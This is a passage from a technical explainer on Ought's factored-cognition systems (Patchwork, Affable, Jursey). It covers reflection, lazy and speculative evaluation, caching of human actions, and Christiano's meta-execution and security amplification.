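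If the pointer also leads to the workspaces above her own, reflection can replace some follow-up questions. Suppose somebody asks H for the area of a football field and she doesn't know which unit to use. Instead of asking the person above, she can ask a helper which unit would be most useful, given the computation in #1. The helper looks at what the answer is for and replies "square metres".

Patchwork has a weaker form of reflection. The pointer `$w1` leads to the workspace that produced the answer `$a1`, which contains similar pointers to the workspaces below it. Each workspace also links to its predecessor, so someone can compare the two and infer that H asked a sub-question or rewrote her notes. But when H unlocks a pointer, only her context changes, and Ought acknowledges that nobody can recover these unlocking steps from the record.

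In the sorting session, five of the seven actions in the top workspace were of this kind, as were twelve of the seventeen overall. The record shows who asked and answered each question, but not whether anybody looked at a letter. If a careless H had asked about the rest of the list without comparing a with b, her workspace would look exactly like a careful H's. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to check the reasoning step by step. Ought thought that to close it, the program would probably have to store the history of contexts and let H open it through a pointer.

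In *Factored Cognition with Reflection*, rmoehn (2019) announced an HCH-like program called Jursey, whose reflection includes what the post calls time travel. Jursey's database keeps its earlier states, so it is easy to go back to them. According to *So what?*, a set of notes on the project, adding complete reflection to a system built like Patchwork takes less than a person-month. However, Jursey's reflection did not work well with automation. A fix seemed possible but would have complicated the program and its interface, and the notes describe it as a lot of work for an insignificant feature.

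Even when the record is complete, people still have to make sense of it. Ought expected this to be difficult because each person sees only a small part, which is also what makes other complex problems difficult for the tree. If the tree could reason well about large computations, it could find out why it fails at hard problems. But it may be unable to reason about large computations until somebody has fixed those failures.

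Ought compared how large a computation can get before it needs reflection with how large a computation has to be to carry out reflection. If the second is larger, Ought wrote, "we are in trouble". Suppose trees work reliably up to 10,000 steps. If checking a tree for mistakes takes 2,000 steps, people can check a tree that has grown somewhat too large and trust the result. If checking takes 50,000 steps, the check is less trustworthy than the computation it is supposed to correct.

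A check that looks at every step separately will run into this problem, because it needs at least as many steps as the original computation. Checking a tree of 20,000 steps would take at least 20,000 more, well over the limit of 10,000. One option is to check only a sample of the steps, at the risk of missing the mistake. Another is to ask questions that divide into nearly independent parts, such as adding up budgets or finding the largest search. A large tree may handle these reliably even if it fails at harder tasks of the same size.

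It is much harder to check whether an argument spread over 500 workspaces is consistent, because the mistake may lie in how two distant parts fit together. Ought wanted reflection for this kind of failure too. It treated the two sizes as a question for experiment. In December 2018, it still listed reflection among the features it planned to combine in a single prototype.

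## Lazy evaluation: waiting for an answer only when its content is needed

In the Patchwork session on the list a, b, c, H received the pointer `$a1` before anyone had answered the corresponding question, and she had to wait only when she opened the pointer. This is a form of *lazy evaluation*, an idea from programming languages.

Suppose a program contains the line `first(2 + 3, slow())`. The function `first` returns the first of its two inputs and ignores the other, and `slow` takes an hour to run. Under *eager* evaluation, the computer works out both inputs before it runs `first`, so it needs an hour to return 5. Under *lazy* evaluation, the computer passes both expressions to `first` unevaluated and works out each one only if `first` uses it, so it returns 5 immediately and never runs `slow`. It would still return 5 if `slow` contained an endless loop, which would keep the eager program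 from ever returning anything.

Lampson (2008), in *Lazy and Speculative Execution*, notes that laziness is the default in Haskell. In other languages, a programmer can get the same effect by wrapping an expression in a function and calling it only when the program needs the value. Lazy code usually can't have side effects, such as changing a stored value. If `slow` also reset a counter, the counter's value would depend on whether anything had used the result. Patchwork avoids this problem because its objects never change, so it shouldn't matter when somebody works out an answer.

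### Delaying the wait and delaying the work

When the lazy program skips `slow`, it avoids both the waiting and the computing. In a tree of people, a system can avoid one without the other. It can delay the wait by giving H a pointer to an answer that does not exist yet, so that she can carry on, and it can delay the work by having nobody start on a question until somebody tries to open the answer. If H asks for a chapter summary and never opens it, delaying the wait is enough to let her finish on time. But unless the system also delays the work, a helper may spend an afternoon on a summary that nobody reads.

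Patchwork's README describes the system as lazy only in the sense that it delays waiting for an answer until its content is needed. It gives no rule for postponing work on questions whose answers nobody has opened. An `ask` opens a new workspace, so somebody can start on the question before anyone needs the answer. Patchwork's scheduler, the part of the program that decides which context to show to which user, could in principle leave such workspaces until last, but the README doesn't describe it doing so.

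In its taxonomy of possible designs, Ought suggested putting off sub-tasks until the final answer required them, and then doing them only in as much detail as the reader of that answer needed. Ought treated this idea, along with caching, as out of scope because delaying sub-tasks reduces the number of calls to H without changing what a tree can solve in principle.

### How an unfinished answer works

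When H asks a question in Patchwork, the system creates an empty address for the answer, which she refers to as `$a1`. The datastore tracks which data exist, which are pending, and which contexts are waiting for each pending item. If H unlocks `$a1` before anyone has replied, the system puts her next context on hold. Once somebody replies, the datastore links the address to the reply and the waiting contexts can continue.

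The README describes a case in which H asks three questions in a row, each of which uses the answer to the one before. For example, if `$1` is a pointer to the novel *Buddenbrooks*, she could take these steps:

1. `ask` Who wrote the book `$1`?
2. `ask` In which town was `$a1` born?
3. `ask` How many people live in `$a2`?
4. `unlock $a3`
5. `reply` with the number

She can take the first four steps without a pause, even if nobody has yet looked at the book. Suppose each helper then opens the pointer in her question. Three of the four workspaces are now on hold:

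| Workspace | Question as its H sees it | What it is waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The original question | The population |
| Population | How many people live in `$1`? | The name of the town |
| Birthplace | In which town was `$1` born? | The name of the author |
| Author | Who wrote the book `$1`? | Nothing |

When the H at the bottom replies "Thomas Mann", the birthplace workspace can continue. The reply "Lübeck" then lets the population workspace continue, and the reply "about 220,000" lets the top workspace continue.

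The chain is no faster than if H opened each answer before asking the next question, because each helper still needs the previous answer. But the top workspace has to wait only once instead of three times. That matters if, as Ought preferred, a different person takes over after every wait, since each handover loses whatever the last person didn't write down. H could avoid waiting altogether by replying with `$a3` unopened. Her workspace would then be finished before anyone had identified the author, and whoever opened the reply would have to wait instead.

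The disadvantage is that H has to word each question without seeing the answers it depends on. If the book turned out to have two authors, "In which town was `$a1` born?" would be the wrong question, and an H who had opened `$a1` first would have asked a different one.

### Ten chapters and one fire

A question such as "Which is the first chapter whose summary mentions the fire?" shows why it helps to delay the work. Suppose the book has ten chapters and each summary takes helpers 40 steps and two hours. H asks for all ten summaries, opens them in order until she finds one that mentions the fire, and replies. If the third summary is the first to mention it, she takes ten steps to ask, three to open summaries and one to reply.

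An eager system has people write all ten summaries, which brings the total to 414 steps. If the system starts on a summary only when H opens it, people write three, and the total is 134. Leaving out the time H herself takes, and assuming enough helpers to write all ten summaries at once, the comparison looks like this:

| First summary to mention the fire | Steps, eager | Steps, lazy | Hours, eager | Hours, lazy |
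|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 52 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 414 | 134 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 421 | 421 | 2 | 20 |

If the fire is equally likely to come up first in any of the ten summaries, the lazy system takes about 237 steps on average, compared with 417 without lazy evaluation. If the fire first comes up in the last summary, or in none of them, the lazy system saves no steps and takes ten times as long.

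H could get much the same saving without lazy evaluation. If she asked for one summary, read it, and asked for the next only if she needed it, she would finish in 127 steps. But this works only because the same H asks for the summaries and searches them. In a larger tree, one helper might prepare the list of summaries and pass it to people with different questions about the book, without knowing how many of the ten they will read. With lazy evaluation, she can include all ten in the list, and other helpers will write only the ones that someone reads.

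The same applies within a summary. Suppose each summary is a message with two pointers, one to a list of events that takes 15 steps to write and one to a discussion of the characters that takes 25. To find the fire in chapter three, H needs three lists of events and no discussions. This reduces the work on summaries from 120 steps to 45, not counting the extra steps to open the inner pointers.

Delaying the work can also prevent people from working in parallel. An H who wants to compare the populations of two towns needs both numbers, but Patchwork's `unlock` opens one pointer at a time. If work starts when she asks, both helpers can begin immediately, but if it starts only when she opens a pointer, nobody looks up the second town until she has the first number. A command that opened several pointers together would solve this. *So what?* mentions parallel unlocks as a possible addition to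 Jursey, though its developer had not thought the feature through.

Some of Ought's other software was eager. Mosaic used a scheduler that made sure sub-questions were resolved before their parents. A later Ought programming tutorial for language models generates sub-questions, answers them all in parallel, and gives the answers to the model as advice on the main question. Answering every sub-question first is reasonable when each answer takes one quick model call and the model will read them all anyway, but it would be much less reasonable if each answer took a person an afternoon.

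### Setting aside a budget for unopened answers

H gets back the unspent part of a sub-question's budget only when the answer arrives. If she moves on while the answer is pending, the system has to keep the whole budget in reserve.

H's 300 steps are more than enough to find the fire in chapter three, but she can't promise 40 steps to each of ten summaries. Her own actions could take up to 21 steps, and after she sets those aside, she can offer only 27 per summary, which isn't enough to write any of them. She has to either go back to asking for one summary at a time, or promise more steps than she has and hope that nobody opens too many summaries.

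Deciding when to release an unused reserve is also hard. If H replies with pointers to all ten summaries, someone higher up may open the one for chapter seven the next day, and the 40 steps for it must still be available. The system could instead take the steps from the budget of whoever opens the pointer, but that person can't tell from the name `$a7` whether opening it will use 5 steps or 500. Patchwork had no budgets, so this problem did not arise. Mosaic let users assign time to a sub-question when they created it, which is before anyone knows whether the answer will be useful.

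### Failure inside an unopened answer

Some questions never get a proper answer. The wording may make no sense, or the helper may run out of budget. In the README, Ought gives an example of what can happen if H has already used the pointer in another question:

> What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?

The person who sees this failure can do little about it, because she didn't ask the question, doesn't know what it was for and can't reword it. The H who could have reworded it never saw the failure, because she passed the pointer on without opening it.

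Suppose the first helper in the *Buddenbrooks* chain can't identify the author. The second helper then has to look for the birthplace of "I can't answer that question" and replies that she can't find such a person. The third can't find the town, so the top H receives a reply that the population couldn't be found, and has to open `$a2` and then `$a1` to discover that the first helper couldn't identify the author. It would be worse if the second helper guessed "London", because the top H would then receive a population of about nine million with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

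Programmers have a standard way of handling this, called a promise. Kowal, in *promise.js*, part of a JavaScript library, defines a promise as a stand-in for a result that may be either a returned value or an error. Code that receives a failed promise can therefore recognise the error without interpreting it as an answer. In Patchwork, by contrast, "I can't answer that question" is ordinary text, and only a person who opens it can tell that it isn't a number.

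### Guessing which way an answer will turn out

One remedy Ought sketched in the README would give each sub-question two possible successor contexts, one for success and one for failure. The system would create only the more likely one. With the question about the author, it would normally assume success and let H go on to ask about the birthplace. If the helper then reported failure, the system would go back to the point where H asked about the author, create the failure context instead, and discard any work that had relied on there being an answer. Someone in the top workspace would then learn that the question had failed and could reword it.

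Computer processors do something similar, called *branch prediction*. When a processor reaches an instruction whose next step depends on a result it doesn't have yet, it guesses the result and carries on. If the guess is wrong, it discards that work and takes the other path. More generally, doing work before knowing whether it will be needed is called *speculative execution*. Speculation risks unnecessary work to avoid a delay, which is the reverse of the tradeoff in lazy evaluation. Lampson treats the two as a pair, and suggests asking of any system whether it could do something lazily or speculatively, and when that would be worthwhile.

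In the ten-chapter example, a system could combine the two by having people write the first three summaries at once and start on the next three only if H found no fire. If the fire is in chapter three, this takes 134 steps, the same as the lazy system, but two hours instead of six. If the fire is in chapter one, people write two summaries that H doesn't need.

Wrong guesses waste more time in a tree of people than in a processor, because the discarded work may be hours of somebody's effort. Even if 95% of questions succeed, a chain of ten has a 40% chance of at least one failure. If people discover an early failure late, they may have to discard most of the work they did after it.

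Ought also considered predicting what an answer would say. If replies to a certain kind of question usually take the form "The answer is #1", the system could show H that sentence immediately and fill in `#1` later. When H opens a pointer, the system could likewise show her the predicted contents and correct them if they turned out to be wrong. This would work well for some routine questions. For example, people who go through a million-item list one item at a time ask a million and one times whether the rest of the list is empty, and "no" is the right guess every time except the last.

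A system that can guess whole answers is close to having a distilled model, and Ought wondered whether speculative execution and distillation could use the same technology. In speculative execution, though, people still answer the question, and the system checks its guess against their answer. A distilled model answers in place of people, so a wrong guess may go uncorrected.

Patchwork included none of this, and its README lists all of it as future work. In December 2018, Ought was planning a single prototype with laziness, speculative execution and reflection. Ought's next update, *What we do and why* (2019), lists that goal as partly done but doesn't name the finished parts. Jursey's developer also considered adding speculative execution but hadn't worked out how.

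Researchers outside Ought have since developed the idea for AI agents. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues borrowed speculative execution from processors to speed up agents that would otherwise take one slow step after another. Their example is a chess game between two advanced agents, which can take hours. For such agents, a wrong guess may waste a few model calls, which is much easier to accept than wasting a person's afternoon.

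## Caching: reusing an action across objects nobody looked at

If someone has already acted in the same context, a system can repeat that action instead of guessing what H will do. Programmers call this *caching* or *memoization*. Before showing a context to a person, the system checks a table of earlier contexts. If it finds a match, it repeats the stored action. Otherwise it asks a person and adds her action to the table.

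Christiano's *alba* includes a simple cache, the Memoizer, which can replace a real learning algorithm. He wrote that this version of the scheme "will actually work, but good luck getting it to do anything". The Memoizer's table starts out empty, so people have to supply every action once.

Without pointers, caching would rarely help, because two questions about real books or lists almost never contain the same text. But a closed pointer looks the same whatever it leads to. If H asks "Is #1 empty?" without opening #1, she would have asked the same question about any other list. Ought points out that the system can therefore reuse her action for every object that #1 could stand for. The stored action uses local names, so when the system repeats it, #1 refers to the new list.

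### Counting any list from a few stored actions

Ought's example is the question "What is the length of list #1?" H finds out whether the list is empty, and if it isn't, she asks for the length of everything after the first item and adds one. She needs six actions to cover both cases:

| What H sees below the question | Her action |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Ask "Is #1 empty?" |
| The answer is yes | Reply 0 |
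| The answer is no | Ask "What is the remainder of list #1?" |
| The remainder is #2 | Ask "What is the length of list #2?" |
| The length of #2 is #3 | Ask "What is 1 + #3?" |
| The sum is #4 | Reply #4 |

Counting a list of three items takes four of these workspaces, one for each item and one for the empty list at the end, and 17 actions in total. People take only six of these actions, and the system takes the other 11 by reusing those six. Counting a list of a million items takes 5,000,002 actions, but people take none of them if the six are already in the table.

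The helpers' work also has to be reusable. To check whether a list is empty, a helper opens one layer and sees either nothing or two closed pointers, so three stored actions are enough. Finding the rest of the list takes two stored actions. Adding one to a number is harder, because the helper has to look at the number. If numbers are ordinary text, counting a million items produces a million different contexts, from "What is 1 + 0?" to "What is 1 + 999,999?"

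In a talk in May 2018, Ought noted that very large numbers would need a nested structure of pointers in any case. Suppose each number is a linked list of digits, starting with the last. To add one, the helper opens the first digit in the list. If it is between 0 and 8, she replies with the next digit up, followed by the unopened pointer to the remaining digits. If it is 9, she asks someone to add one to the rest, and puts a 0 in front of the result. This takes 14 stored actions, ten of them for the ten digits. In total, 25 stored actions can count the items in a list of any length.

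Suppose H opens the first three items before doing anything else, to see what she is counting. If the items are numbers from 0 to 99, there are a million possible contexts. An action stored for a list that starts 17, 4, 62 does not apply to one that starts 17, 4, 63, even though the items' values don't affect the length. If she opens ten items, there are 10²⁰ possible contexts, and the system will almost never find a match.

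Some tasks require someone to look at the objects. In the Patchwork session on the list a, b, c, H compared two letters herself, so each of the 676 possible pairs of the 26 letters needed its own stored action. The letters stayed in view while she waited for an answer about the rest of the list, so each pair also needed its own stored actions for the later steps. If she had asked a helper "Does #1 come before #2?", only the helper would have seen the letters, and H's own actions would have been the same for every pair. That adds a question to every comparison, but people have to answer it only once for each pair.

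### How Patchwork recognises a repeat

When someone writes a message, Ought's Patchwork checks whether an identical message is already in its datastore. If so, it keeps only the original and returns the original's address. This is called *deduplication*. Two messages count as identical if they have the same text and their pointers lead to the same stored objects.

The same rule applies to pending answers. Suppose one helper is looking up where Thomas Mann was born and another is looking up where his brother Heinrich was born. The first replies "Lübeck". When the second gives the same reply, the datastore makes the second answer's address an alias for the first answer's address, so both lead to one copy of "Lübeck".

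Deduplication makes large objects easy to compare. If two people separately build a million-item list with the same items in the same arrangement, the matching pieces get the same addresses. So do the messages that point to those pieces, all the way up to the list itself. Patchwork can then match a question about one list to the same question about the other without going through the items again.

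Patchwork's scheduler stores contexts and the actions people took in them. To reuse an action on a different list, it has to compare contexts as H sees them, because the addresses behind the closed pointers will differ. Local names make this possible because the list a question is about can always appear as `$1`, which keeps the text of the context the same.

### Two questions that automated an interpreter

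Derek Elkins tested how far caching could go in Affable, Ought's Haskell successor to Patchwork. He wanted to verify that a finite number of human actions could automate any computation, and he used the *lambda calculus*, a very small programming language that can express any program.

The language has three kinds of expression, which a programming tutorial by Might encodes as three forms of a single Haskell data type. A variable is a name, such as *x*. A function takes an input and returns a result. For example, λx.x returns its input. An application is a function together with the input it receives. In (λx.x)(λy.y), the function λx.x receives λy.y and returns it unchanged.

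Elkins had people's actions in Affable carry out the steps of a *CEK machine*, a standard design for an interpreter. At each step, the machine has an expression to evaluate, a record of the values of variables, and a record of what to do with the result. He asked "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for just two terms:

$$(\lambda x.x)(\lambda y.y) \qquad\qquad (\lambda x.\lambda y.x)(\lambda w.w)(\lambda z.z)$$

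The second term contains a function that takes two inputs and returns the first, so the result is λw.w. Unlike the other term, it requires the machine to look past *y* to find *x*, because the machine has recorded values for both by the time it needs the value of *x*. In a longer term, there might be a hundred other variables to look past, but that only takes more repetitions of the same step.

After these two questions, Affable could evaluate every later term without asking anyone. These terms included infinite loops, which it could run indefinitely, and exponentiation with Church numerals, which represent a number *n* as a function that applies another function *n* times.

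Affable can export its stored actions as fairly readable Haskell code, and Elkins checked the result by reading it. This is better evidence than test runs, which would cover only the terms he tried. The export also helps anyone who wants to inspect a tree's reasoning, since a few pages of code can describe millions of steps.

The test therefore shows that people need to supply only finitely many actions to automate any computation. In the earlier argument that a tree can run any program, a person still had to carry out each step. But Elkins knew which steps to take because computer scientists had worked out the CEK machine decades before. On open questions, people must find good steps before caching can repeat them.

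It is also unclear how many stored actions an open question would need. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who gave Ought's 2018 talk, asked whether a lookup table could hold everything H needs to know how to do, or whether there would be so many questions in different fields that only sophisticated machine learning could imitate H. In July 2018, Ought planned to delay extensive experiments until it had a web app with caching. But it then ran trials in apps without automation, so they did not measure how often a stored action could have been reused.

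### When the same context doesn't get the same action

Patchwork repeats actions on the assumption that H always does the same thing in the same context. H did not do so in the session on the list a, b, c. In the first workspace, H saw "Is the list `[$1: $2 $3]` sorted?" and opened the first item. In the third workspace, H saw the same text and opened the rest of the list. With caching, Patchwork would have opened the first item again, and the third workspace would have taken four actions instead of three.

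That difference is harmless, but people also make mistakes. In Ought's talk, Stuhlmüller said the assumption that everyone is essentially identical was "obviously false", and he made it only to simplify the problem. Suppose people choose the wrong action 1% of the time in a context that recurs 10,000 times. Without caching, about 100 actions will be wrong. With caching, there is a 99% chance that all 10,000 are right and a 1% chance that all are wrong. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but with caching, no later person sees the same context and has a chance to do better.

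Several people could vote on an action before the system stores it. In 2019, Ought was looking into giving the same subtask to several people and taking a vote on their answers. If three people are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, a majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Caching limits the extra work, since the system needs the votes only once per context. But Ought was then asking people to choose between two answers, which makes votes easy to count. When the action is asking a sub-question, three people might each ask a different but sensible one, and there would be no majority.

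*dwimmer*, another of Christiano's question-answering programs, lets users fix bad actions afterwards. The command `correct` removes the stored rule behind an action and asks the user for a new one. Somebody still has to notice that the action was bad, and any answers that relied on it may need redoing.

### When the wording or the budget differs

An exact match also requires the same wording. "What is the length of list #1?" and "How many items does #1 have?" are different contexts, so people would have to supply the six counting actions again. Caching limits this problem within a single procedure, because the system repeats the first person's sub-questions word for word. The variation comes from people working on different tasks, such as calculating an average or finding a median, who may ask for the length in different ways.

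Ought suggested training software to recognise when two questions probably mean the same thing. A false match can do much more harm than a missed one, which wastes a few minutes of someone's time. If the software treats "Is #1 sorted?" as equivalent to "Is #1 sorted by date?", it may approve a list in alphabetical order without anyone looking at it. In the 2018 talk, Ought wanted such software to leave a context to a person whenever the match was uncertain, because even a low rate of false matches could lead to a series of inappropriate actions.

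Ought trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to imitate the steps people took to break down numerical questions, such as how many cells there are in a tiny frog. Even with a highly structured format, its predictions matched the human steps only 15% of the time.

The notes H writes for her successor cause a similar problem. A note such as "The driver's brother may be lying" could be very useful, but it makes the context so specific that the system is unlikely to have a stored action for it. In Ought's talk, ease of automation was one reason to keep questions and answers short, although short messages leave less room for what a successor might need.

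Budgets can prevent matches even when everything else is the same. Suppose H starts counting a list of 1,000 items with a budget of 100,000 steps, and each sub-question gets a little less than the question above it. If the budget is visible, every level shows a different number, so people have to supply the six actions 1,000 times.

Ought listed three possible remedies in Patchwork's README. One, which Christiano had used in some of his programs, is to round the budget H sees to the nearest power of ten. Budgets from 1 to 100,000 then appear as six numbers, so the table needs at most 36 actions for the list instead of 6,000. H sees 10,000 whether she has 9,000 steps or 12,000. She can still give half her budget to a sub-question, as long as the software keeps the exact count.

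The budget could also go behind a pointer, #b. An H who needs to know roughly how much she has left can ask "What is the nearest power of 10 for budget #b?" Any other H can act without looking at the budget, so the system can reuse her action for any budget. The remaining option is to replace exact matching with a prediction scheme that treats sufficiently similar contexts as equivalent.

### Why automating 90% of the actions isn't enough

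Even a high rate of reuse may not make a large tree practical. In Ought's talk, Stuhlmüller gave the example of a tree that goes through every potential sub-phrase of a paragraph, where the number of actions grows exponentially. He argued that automating 90% of the actions would not be enough.

If a tree doubles in size with each level, a tree of *n* levels takes roughly 2ⁿ actions. Automating 90% leaves

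$$\frac{2^n}{10} \approx 2^{\,n-3.3}$$

for people to do, which is about as much work as a tree with three fewer levels. For a tree of 50 levels, this is still 113 trillion actions. At a minute each, they would take more than 200 million years of work. Automating 99.9% would save about ten levels.

The list example avoids this problem for people, because the number of stored actions stays at 25 however long the list is. But the computer still has to carry out every action. If it can repeat a million stored actions per second, a tree of 50 levels will take about 36 years, and each further level will double the time. Stuhlmüller concluded that a system has to automate whole subtrees and learn to do so from a number of examples that doesn't grow exponentially.

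Storing answers as well as actions sometimes achieves this. A commenter on the talk compared memoization to *dynamic programming*, a method that solves each sub-problem once and reuses the result. In the plain-text simulation of a Turing machine, a 30-step calculation took more than two billion questions, but only a few thousand were distinct. If the system stores the answers, it can skip the subtree under every repeated question.

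This doesn't help if the questions are different, as they may be for the sub-phrases of a paragraph. The system then needs a distilled model, which answers the question at the top of a subtree without running the subtree, but keeps no record of the steps. A commenter therefore asked why anyone should break a question that a person can answer into tiny steps if developers then discard the steps and train a model on the top-level question and answer. The commenter did see the point of a tree for questions too hard for one person to answer alone.

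## Meta-execution: letting a tree of questions choose each action

Caching lets a system reuse an action only if someone has already acted in the same context. When a user types a question that nobody has typed before, H has to read it and decide what to do. In *meta-execution*, the system gives this decision to a tree of people. It hides the context behind a pointer and asks the tree what action to take there, so each person may see only a word or a letter of the user's question.

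Christiano proposed meta-execution as a way to combine copies of an agent into one that is more capable and harder to manipulate. He summarizes it as "annotated functional programming + strong HCH + a level of indirection". Annotated functional programming uses fixed messages and pointers. Strong HCH adds pointers to agents. The level of indirection is asking what to do in a context instead of acting in it directly.

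### Pointers to agents

In *weak* HCH, H asks a question, gets an answer, and has no further contact with the agent that answered. In *strong* HCH, she can keep a pointer to that agent, use it for follow-up questions, or put it in a message for somebody else to use.

Agents never change, so asking agent A a question creates a new agent, A′, who remembers the question. H can therefore ask A the same question in ten different ways without one wording affecting the answer to another, or continue with A′ to build on the first answer.

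In Ought's example of passing agents on, H asks one agent to have two others, @2 and @3, debate a question and return a list of their arguments. If @2 has read the evidence on one side and @3 the evidence on the other, H can set up the debate without reading either.

An agent can also stand for a way of comparing things. Christiano's example is a request for the smallest element of a list "according to [blue]", where [blue] is an agent who can compare two elements. The people who search the list don't need to know whether [blue] compares prices or the quality of poems. An agent can also stand for something it has seen. If a different person reads each word of a sentence, the sentence becomes a list of pointers to those people, and H can ask one of them "Is your word a verb?" without reading the word herself.

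In *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), Alex Zhu describes strong HCH more loosely, as agents who can talk to each other directly and share an external memory. Under Christiano's rule that objects never change, adding to this memory would mean making a new version and passing on a pointer to it. Zhu also notes that most people use "HCH" for the weak kind, while Christiano had come to use it for the strong kind.

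Strong HCH may give H a reason to stop breaking problems down. A commenter pointed out that if H's helpers are trained models that are already better than she is, she could send the whole problem to one model and keep returning to its latest version, letting the model build up its own understanding over a long conversation. The designer could tell her not to do this, but the commenter thought the designer would then have to choose between security and capability.

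### From an input to an output

Meta-execution begins with a message such as "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The colours are names for closed pointers. The state contains whatever the agent should remember from one input to the next.

Suppose [red] leads to a note that the user prefers metric units, and [blue] leads to the question "How long is a marathon?" The H at the top can look at another part of the tree of messages, create an agent, send an agent a message, or reply. She might proceed like this:

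| H's action | What she gets back |
|---|---|
| Create an agent | [green], who has seen nothing yet |
| Ask [green] what kind of answer [blue] needs | "A distance" |
| Ask [green] whether [red] has anything about how to state distances | "Yes, [black]" |
| Ask [green] for the answer to [blue], given [black] | [white] |
| Reply that the agent should output [white] and add this exchange to its state | |

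H has handled the request without reading the question or the answer.

The software can't show H's reply to the user yet, because the reply is a message containing pointers and the user needs a string of characters. So the software asks the tree what string the agent should output, then asks for that string's first character and the rest of the string. To identify a character, it asks for the character's numerical code. If that answer is also a message, the software can ask whether the number is zero and whether it is even, then repeat these questions for half the number, rounded down.

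In the standard ASCII code, for example, the character "4" is 52. Repeated halving gives 26, 13, 6, 3, 1 and 0, which takes seven questions about whether a number is zero and six about whether it is even. The complete output "42 km" takes 69 such questions, not counting those that halve the numbers or find the end of the string. This is a lot of work, but a simple program can interpret "yes" and "no" reliably, and it can ask again if it gets any other reply. The new state does not need to be converted this way and can remain a message, which [red] will refer to when the next input arrives.

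In Christiano's *alba* code, the construction is `Meta(HCH(A, n))`. `HCH(A, n)` builds a tree from copies of A with a budget of *n* operations, and `Meta` turns the tree into a single agent by asking the tree what that agent should do. The resulting agent takes inputs and gives outputs just as A does, so a designer can use it in place of A in another tree.

### What the indirection changes

Ought writes *M*ₕ for a system *M* that gets its actions from H. In meta-execution, something else replaces H. Whenever the system needs an action, it puts the question "What action should we take in context #1?" to another tree, which does get its actions from H:

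$$M_H \;\longrightarrow\; M_{M_H}$$

The work now has two levels. The *object-level* tree deals with the user's task, such as explaining why a character did something. The *meta-level* trees choose each action in the object-level tree. H takes part only in the meta-level trees.

In the Patchwork session on the list a, b, c, the same moment would look like this:

| | Plain system | Meta-execution |
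|---|---|---|
| What H sees | Is the list `[$1: [$2: a] [$3: [$4: b] $5]]` sorted? | What action should we take in context #1? |
| What she does | Compares the letters and asks whether `$3` is sorted | Asks helpers about the contents of #1 |
| What her reply is for | To answer the question about the list | To tell the software which action to take in the list's workspace |

Under meta-execution, choosing a single action in a list's workspace can take a whole tree of questions. H might ask what type of question #1 contains and learn that it is about whether a list is in order. She might then ask whether any neighbouring items are in the wrong order, and which part of the list nobody has checked. If the replies are "no" and #2, she can tell the software to ask whether #2 is sorted.

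Ought hides the context behind pointers, down to single letters. The pointer #1 might expand to "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". Expanding #2 gives one pointer to the word's first letter and another to the letters after it. An H who expands only the first letter sees "R" and doesn't know whether the word is "Read" or "Repeat".

Donovan asked on the forum LessWrong what would be left of Christiano's scheme without the indirection. His best guess was that the tree would start with the user's specific question instead of the generic question of what to do next. This corresponds to Ought's *M*ₕ. He also asked whether strong HCH with pointers mainly makes the system more capable and the indirection mainly makes it more secure.

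That is a helpful first approximation, but each part does some of both. Pointers already give some protection in the plain system, since a book can't mislead an H who passes it on unopened. The indirection extends this protection to the wording of the question, which H would otherwise have to read. It also makes stored actions useful in more contexts, which has little to do with security.

Ought compares meta-execution with reflection, which lets people examine a computation after it has happened. Meta-execution lets them plan each step beforehand. In the plain system, an H who sees an odd question simply acts on it. In meta-execution, several people may discuss how to handle the question before anything happens in the object-level tree.

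### Actions for contexts nobody has seen

In Ought's view, caching without meta-execution can never fully automate the response to a new context. If someone asks the first question about dimes, such as how many would fill a bathtub, a system with only caching has no stored action and needs a person. With meta-execution, the top-level context in the meta-level tree is always "What action should we take in context #1?", so people need to supply the first action only once.

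New words needn't cause a problem further down either. Suppose a helper has to look up "dimes" in a dictionary stored as a tree, with a branch for each letter. She opens the first letter, "d", takes the corresponding branch, and passes on the rest of the word. The next helper does the same with "i". A few dozen stored actions are enough to find any word in the dictionary, including words nobody has looked up before.

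Understanding the question and choosing a sensible first step, such as asking for the volume of a dime, is harder for the system than finding the dictionary entry. For the system to do this without people, its stored actions would have to amount to a program for reading English and planning how to answer questions. Nobody had a design for such a program as explicit as the one Derek Elkins followed for his interpreter.

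Meta-execution therefore makes full automation possible in principle, but people have to supply the general method first. Christiano experimented with the idea in *dwimmer*, which made him more optimistic about meta-execution, but he was ambivalent about whether it was a practical way to automate programming in the short term.

Ought decided to postpone meta-execution. For a long period before meta-execution can do anything without people, every object-level action takes a lot of meta-level work. If choosing one action takes 200 meta-level steps, the 17 actions that checked the list a, b, c would take 3,400 steps. If the system also used meta-execution to choose each of those steps, it would need 680,000.

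Caching reduces this, but the reuse rate has to be very high. If the system can reuse 99% of the 200 steps, people still have to take two steps for each object-level action, which is slower than having one person choose the action directly. At 99.5%, the two methods take the same human work, and meta-execution saves work only above that rate.

Ought also pointed out that the meta-level tree is an ordinary question-answering tree, so it will choose poor actions if the basic system doesn't work well. It preferred to improve that system on practical tasks first, and thought little would be lost by waiting, since a designer could switch to meta-execution later. This seems right for a project that aimed to find out whether people could break tasks down at all. But the trials that followed could provide only indirect evidence about meta-execution, because participants read their questions as ordinary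 text.

### Reading an input in harmless pieces

Christiano's other reason for meta-execution was to make the group harder to attack than any of its members, by splitting each question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. He called this *security amplification*.

This works only if sub-questions really are simpler than the questions they come from. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives a condition for this. He writes μ(*Q*) for the probability that his procedure for drawing random questions produces question *Q*. The less likely a question is, the more complex it counts as:

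$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

Half the time, the procedure draws some question and then picks at random one of the *N* sub-questions that come up in answering it. If the sub-question *Q*′ can come from several parent questions, *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on, then

$$\mu(Q') > \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

If no parent contributes more than 1/(2*N*) of the sum, then *Q*′ is more likely than any of its parents, and therefore simpler. If each question has 16 sub-questions, the limit is 1/32, so a sub-question has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent.

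Christiano's example is the sub-question "When did [a] happen?", which could come up when answering "Did [a] help cause the Great Depression?" or "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" If there are 40 equally likely parent questions with 16 sub-questions each, the sub-question is at least 1.25 times as likely as any one parent. If there are only 20 parents, the formula doesn't guarantee that the sub-question is simpler.

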